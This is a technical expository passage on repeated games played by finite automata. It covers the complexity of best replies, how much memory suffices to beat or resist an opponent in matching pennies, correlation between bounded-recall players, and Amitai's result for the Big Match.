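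If Player 1 can use any computer program, Player 2 may have no best reply that a program can play. Nachbar and Zame show this in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* for Turing machines, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory. This is consistent with the theorem on summaries, which guarantees that Player 2 needs no information about the past beyond the summary, but not that a program can work out the right action from it. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (2017) shows that finding a best reply is NP-complete when the game has a limited number of rounds and Player 1's program has to run in time polynomial in that number.

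In all these problems, the input includes the opponent's strategy or a lottery over strategies. *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke, 2024) considers problems in which it does not. For a fixed number of players, the input is a stochastic game with a long-run average payoff, an error ε and a limit on each player's number of memory states. After each stage, the players receive signals that may or may not reveal the state, the actions and the payoffs. They may randomise both their actions and their memory updates. The input gives each memory limit in unary, so a limit of 1,000 counts as 1,000 symbols instead of four digits. This is reasonable because a written-out strategy has to list what to do in every memory state.

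Bose and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide, using memory polynomial in the input length, whether there is an ε-equilibrium within these limits, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy within that player's limit. In a zero-sum game, polynomial memory also suffices to decide whether Player 1 has a strategy within the limit that comes within ε of a given payoff against every opponent within theirs. If ε is positive and a solution with error below ε/3 exists, finding a suitable strategy or equilibrium belongs to FNP^NP, the class of search problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems.

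Part of this difficulty remains with a single player and no memory. Bose and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether such a player can reach a target with at least a given probability. In their construction, chance selects one clause of a logical formula, and the player, without knowing which, sets the variables to true or false one at a time. The player is certain to succeed only if these values satisfy every clause. Finding such values is a standard NP-hard problem, even though an optimal strategy needs neither memory nor randomness.

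## What is extra memory worth when both players are automata?

A player who knows the opponent's deterministic automaton has a best reply with no more memory states than that automaton. If the opponent chose the automaton at random, the player must first find out which one was chosen, and this can take far more memory.

To measure the value of extra memory, suppose Player 1 can choose any deterministic automaton with at most n memory states, and Player 2 any with at most m. Each player may choose an automaton at random before play, but neither randomises afterwards. This initial randomisation does not count towards an automaton's size, so Player 1 can randomise over all n-state automata. The two automata then play a repeated zero-sum game for the long-run average payoff. Together they have at most nm combinations of memory states, so some combination must recur. Play then repeats in a cycle,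 and the average payoff converges.

The main example is matching pennies, also called Odd and Even. At every stage each player chooses Heads or Tails, and Player 1 scores 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. The value of a single stage is 1/2, but Player 1 gets 0 if Player 2 can predict every action. When n and m are equal, the players' positions are the same up to relabelling the actions, so the repeated game is worth exactly 1/2. We want to know how large m must be before the value falls towards 0.

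Neyman calls the zero-sum theory trivial without the ban on randomising during play, because an automaton that randomises internally needs at most two memory states to toss a fair coin at every stage and secure 1/2, however large m is.

### Why a lottery hides the cycle

Suppose Player 1 uses a single ten-state automaton that Player 2 knows. As long as Player 2 matches at every stage, each of Player 1's states has one fixed successor. One of the ten states must recur within eleven stages, and Player 1 then repeats the same predictable actions forever.

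Player 1 can avoid this by tossing a coin ten times before play and then repeating the ten results for ever, whatever Player 2 does. This also takes ten memory states, one for each position in the cycle, but there are 1,024 equally likely cycles. Player 2 can only guess for the first ten stages. After that, Player 1's first ten actions determine all the later ones, and Player 2 could repeat them with enough memory. Recording them directly takes 2,047 memory states: 1,023 for the incomplete records of the first ten stages, including the empty one, and 1,024 for going round the complete cycles.

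If Player 2's automaton has only 100 memory states, it can get through a round without error on at most 100 of the 1,024 cycles, because the ten guesses it makes from any given starting state are all correct for exactly one cycle. On the other 924 or more, it makes at least one error in every round. Player 1 therefore earns at least 0.1 × 924/1,024, or about 0.09.

### Ben-Porath's theorem

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, used a count of this kind to show that a moderate advantage in size barely helps. If m is at least n and (log m)/n tends to 0 as n grows, the value of the repeated game tends to the value of a single stage. This condition holds whenever m is a polynomial in n, so even n¹⁰⁰ states do not help Player 2 noticeably once n is large enough.

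In matching pennies, Player 1 repeats a cycle of n coin tosses. Consider one round of the cycle, with Player 2's automaton starting the round in a given memory state. Each guess depends only on that state and on the tosses already revealed in the round, so it is right with probability 1/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that more than a share 1/2 + ε of the n guesses are right is at most exp(−2ε²n). Player 2's automaton could start the round in any of m memory states. The probability that at least one of them does this well against the cycle Player 1 has drawn is therefore at most

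m × exp(−2ε²n).

If none of them does, Player 1 earns at least 1/2 − ε in every round, however long the game lasts. Player 2 may see the cycle many times, but can remember what they saw only as one of m memory states.

The table shows what this argument guarantees Player 1 when m = n².

| Player 1's states | Player 2's states | Player 1's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 0.46 |
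| 100,000 | 10 billion | 0.49 |

In other zero-sum games, Player 1 draws each action in the cycle from an optimal mixed strategy of the stage game. Player 2 can use the same method, with a cycle of length m, to stop Player 1 from getting much more than the value.

The same limit appears when both players choose the size of their automata and incur a penalty proportional to that size. Baskov (2019) proves in *Equilibrium payoffs in repeated two-player zero-sum games of finite automata* that the value approaches that of a single stage as the penalty tends to 0.

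### One fixed cycle against a smaller opponent

A player with a much larger automaton does not need to randomize. Neyman proves that if n is large compared with m log m, there is a single cycle of n actions that secures nearly the value against every m-state automaton.

For m = 10, there are about 10²⁴ automata, if we count each choice of initial memory state separately. The probability that a given automaton guesses more than 60% of a cycle of 2,800 random tosses correctly is at most exp(−56), or about 5 in 10²⁵. The probability that at least one of the 10²⁴ automata does so is therefore at most about 1/2. So at least one cycle of this length guarantees Player 1 a payoff of 0.4 against all of them.

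Player 1 needs such a long cycle because Player 2 observes Player 1's actions. *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality* (Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, 2007) considers players who fix their whole sequence of actions in advance and observe nothing. In that setting, Player 1 can guarantee 5/11 against any cycle of at most ten actions by repeating five Heads and six Tails. Because 11 is prime, each position in Player 2's cycle meets all 11 of Player 1's actions equally often, so Player 2 can do no better than to choose Tails every time. A Player 2 who observes Player 1's actions can exploit the same cycle with only two memory states, by copying Player 1's previous action and erring at only two stages in every 11.

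### Enough memory to beat every opponent

With enough memory, Player 2 can find out how Player 1 is playing and hold the long-run payoff to 0. In Ben-Porath's construction, Player 2 starts with a list of all automata with n memory states, assumes that Player 1 is using the first one, and plays the best reply to it. When Player 1's action contradicts the assumption, Player 2 switches to another automaton that fits the play so far. Player 2 eventually settles on a reply that works for ever, and does not need a lottery. By Makarov's count, this takes n²ⁿ⁺² × 2ⁿ memory states in matching pennies, or about 10²⁵ for n = 10.

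Makarov reduces the number to 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n. If Player 2 is going to match every time, how Player 1's automaton responds to a mismatch is irrelevant. Player 2 therefore needs to know only the chain of memory states that the automaton goes through while the choices keep matching, and the actions it plays there. With ten memory states (n = 10), there are at most 20,480 such chains, compared with about 10²⁴ automata.

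Player 2 can therefore try chains one after another, moving on after each mismatch. But a mismatch sends Player 1's automaton to a memory state that Player 2 cannot work out from the chain, so Player 2 does not know which chain to try next. Makarov includes many copies of every chain and puts them in a random order. For any one automaton of Player 1, the probability that all the attempts fail is tiny. The sum of these probabilities over all n-state automata is still less than 1, so some order of the chains beats every such automaton. For n = 10, the proof gives Player 2 an automaton with fewer than a billion memory states.

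Makarov also proves that about 2ⁿ memory states are necessary. Player 1 may repeat any cycle of n actions, and to match it for ever Player 2's automaton must go through a cycle of memory states that produces the same actions. Each memory state has only one successor after a match, so two different cycles cannot share a memory state. For n = 10, there are 99 cycles of exactly ten actions, ignoring the starting point and excluding repetitions of shorter cycles, and they need 990 memory states. By the same argument, cycles of one to nine actions need another 976, for a total of 1,966.

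If Player 2 may choose its automaton at random and accepts a small risk of failure, about half a million memory states are enough for n = 10. In a construction from Neyman's survey, Player 2's automaton makes repeated attempts to predict Player 1's actions. For each attempt, Player 2 randomly draws ten predictions before play, and also draws which of the ten to return to after the last. All ten are correct with probability 1/1,024. By then Player 1's automaton must be back in a memory state it occupied at one of those ten stages. With probability at least 1/10, Player 2 has drawn the matching return position, and every later prediction is also correct. Each attempt uses ten memory states and succeeds with probability at least 1/10,240, so the chance that 51,200 attempts all fail is less than 1%.

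The table collects the figures for a ten-state Player 1.

| Player 2's memory states | Result in matching pennies |
|---|---|
| 10 | Player 2 can match a known automaton at every stage; against a lottery, the value is 1/2 |
| 100 | Player 1 can guarantee at least 0.09 |
| Fewer than 1,966 | No single automaton beats every opponent in all but finitely many rounds |
| 512,000 | A lottery holds Player 1 below 0.01 |
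| Fewer than 1 billion | A single automaton beats every opponent (Makarov) |
| About 10²⁵ | Ben-Porath's construction beats every opponent |

### The threshold for prediction

Player 2 can effectively predict Player 1 if, whatever the payoffs of the stage game, Player 2 can with high probability play a best reply to Player 1's current action at nearly every stage. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that when both players randomize over deterministic automata and n is large, the memory threshold for effective prediction is mⁿ, where m is the number of actions available to the player with fewer actions. The threshold is 2ⁿ in matching pennies, and would still be 2ⁿ if Player 1 had a hundred actions and Player 2 had two, because Player 2 only needs to know which of two replies is better.

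The value is continuous at the threshold. It tends to 0 if m grows like 2.001ⁿ and stays slightly above 0 if m grows like 1.999ⁿ. Just below the threshold, Player 2 can save memory by tolerating a few errors. Against any deterministic plan of Player 1, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 guesses is entirely correct, but about 79 million are wrong at no more than five stages. Player 2 therefore needs to store far fewer random sequences to have a good chance that one is nearly right.

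For sizes well below the threshold, Neyman (2006), in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, gives a complete answer when Player 1 ignores Player 2's actions and so can only repeat a cycle. Player 2 has log₂ m bits of memory with which to reproduce a cycle of n actions, or R = (log₂ m)/n bits per action. This is a problem of data compression. In matching pennies, the smallest share δ of errors that Player 2 can achieve is the solution, between 0 and 1/2, of

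−δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) = 1 − R.

| Player 2's memory states | Bits per action | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Any polynomial in n | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.19ⁿ | 1/4 | 0.21 |
| 1.41ⁿ | 1/2 | 0.11 |
| 1.68ⁿ | 3/4 | 0.04 |
| 2ⁿ | 1 | 0 |

With one bit for every three actions, for example, Player 2 could remember every third action and guess the others, and would err at a third of the stages on average. Player 2 does better by remembering which action occurs more often in each group of three and predicting it three times. This produces no errors if all three actions are the same and one error otherwise, so Player 2 errs at a quarter of the stages on average. Longer groups lower the error rate further, towards 0.17.

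Neyman shows that the limit for this case stays the same even if Player 2's automaton has a clock and can randomise its actions and updates. A random cycle therefore protects Player 1 against such an opponent too.

Player 2 can reach the same accuracy with a single deterministic automaton. *Learning Cycle Length Through Finite Automata* (Peretz, 2013) constructs one using only an upper bound n on the length of Player 1's cycle, and play begins to repeat after about 4n stages. A deterministic automaton would need too much memory to find the exact length in that time, because the number of stages multiplied by the number of bits of memory must be at least of order n². Peretz's automaton instead looks for a large divisor of the length, which is easier to find and is enough to organise the predictions.

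If Player 1 observes Player 2, Player 1 can still guarantee at least the payoffs in the table by ignoring what they see. Neyman and Spencer leave open whether observing helps Player 1 get more. They also leave open how much memory Player 2 needs for a particular set of payoffs, which may be less than the threshold.

### An opponent with unlimited memory

*Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) keeps the limit on Player 1's automaton but lets Player 2 use any strategy. At each stage, Player 2 can then predict the action that most of the automata consistent with Player 1's play so far would take next. Each error rules out at least half of these automata. For n = 10, there are about 10²³ automata at the start, so Player 2 makes at most 76 errors in the whole game, whichever automaton Player 1 has drawn. Over 1,000 stages, Player 1 therefore averages at most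 0.076.

The largest possible number of errors is of order n log n, so Player 1's average tends to 0 in games much longer than n log n stages. In a game of at most n stages, Player 1 still gets 1/2, because an n-state automaton can play n separate coin tosses without repeating any. Neyman conjectures that Player 1 can stay close to the value in every game much shorter than n log n stages.

Neyman and Okada (2009) extend the majority vote to games in which Player 1's set of deterministic plans grows during play. Player 2 cannot take a vote among infinitely many plans, so she divides the game into blocks. Within each block, she treats two plans as one if they cannot differ before the block ends. The number of errors in the block is then at most log₂ of the number of plans that remain distinct. If this logarithm grows more slowly than the number of stages, Player 2 can choose the blocks so that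 errors become increasingly rare, and Player 1 gets 0 in the long run.

If the number of plans grows exponentially, the vote argument is no longer enough, and Neyman and Okada use the entropy bound that limits a player with half a bit per stage to 1/4. The entropy of the whole play is the sum of the entropies of Player 1's actions, each given the play before it, so Player 1 can choose how to spread that entropy over the stages.

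If Player 1 spread half a bit of randomness per stage evenly, Player 1 would choose Tails with probability 0.11 at every stage, and Player 2 would err only 11% of the time. Player 1 therefore does better to concentrate the randomness in half of the stages. When Player 2 has half a bit of memory per stage, Player 2 does better to spread it over all the stages, which lowers the errors from 25% to 11%.

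### Two players against one

These values also matter in games where the players' interests are not opposed. An equilibrium must give each player at least what they could secure if the others tried to minimize their payoff. With two players, this amount is the value of a zero-sum game, so Ben-Porath's theorem determines the equilibrium payoffs in the limit. With three players, two may coordinate against the third.

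In *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, Bavly and Peretz (2019) give a three-player version of matching pennies. Player 3 loses 1 if all three choices match and nothing otherwise. If Players 1 and 2 toss separate coins, Player 3 loses 1/4 on average. If they could share a coin and always make the same choice, Player 3 would lose 1/2 on average.

In Bavly and Peretz's model, each player independently picks a deterministic bounded-recall strategy at random. Players 1 and 2 may still be able to act as if they shared a coin. They see each other's actions and can base later choices on them, and if Player 3 has forgotten the earlier actions, the later ones look like the results of a common toss. Player 3 can counter this by using some actions as reminders, since a player with bounded recall also remembers their own recent actions.

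Bavly and Peretz show that if Players 1 and 2 recall at most k stages and Player 3 recalls m, the correlation between the first two players' actions is at most proportional to k/m. Even when m is 10,000 times k and both are large, this bound allows Player 3 to lose up to about 0.03 more than 1/4. Bavly and Peretz also prove a version for finite automata. Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2015), in *The complexity of interacting automata*, find that a correlated pair of m-state automata resembles, in some respects, one automaton of size comparable to m log m.

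### Deterministic automata in the Big Match

In matching pennies, Player 2 needs exponentially more memory than Player 1 to gain a lasting advantage. In the Big Match, polynomially more memory than Player 2 is enough for Player 1. When both players use automata of limited size and Player 2's has n states, Player 1 can secure a payoff of 1 with a number of states polynomial in n, although the value of the unrestricted game is only 1/2. Neyman reports that Mor Amitai proved this in 1989.

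One way to do this for n = 10 is as follows:

1. Player 1 plays Bottom for nine stages. As long as Player 1 plays Bottom, Player 2's deterministic automaton must by then be in a cycle of at most ten actions.
2. Player 1 continues with Bottom and waits for a Left. If none ever comes, Player 1 receives 1 at every stage.
3. After a Left, Player 1 checks whether another comes every d stages, starting with d = 1. At the first Right in one of these places, Player 1 waits for a new Left and tries the next larger d.
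4. After ten Lefts in a row at the same spacing, Player 1 plays Top when the next is due.

Ten checks cover every position in Player 2's cycle that this spacing can reach, so Top is certain to meet Left. Some spacing d must pass the test, because if no smaller d works, d eventually equals the length of the cycle. The procedure takes fewer than 600 memory states and never randomises. It works against every ten-state deterministic automaton, so choosing among them at random does not help Player 2.

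If Player 2's automaton could randomise internally, it would need only one memory state to toss a fair coin at every stage and hold Player 1 to 1/2. Internal randomness helps Player 1 much less. Amitai also proved that when Player 1's automaton has random updates, Player 2 has a reply that keeps Player 1 within ε of the best stationary guarantee, which is 0 in the Big Match. The number of memory states in that reply depends on the game and on ε, but not on the size of Player 1's automaton.
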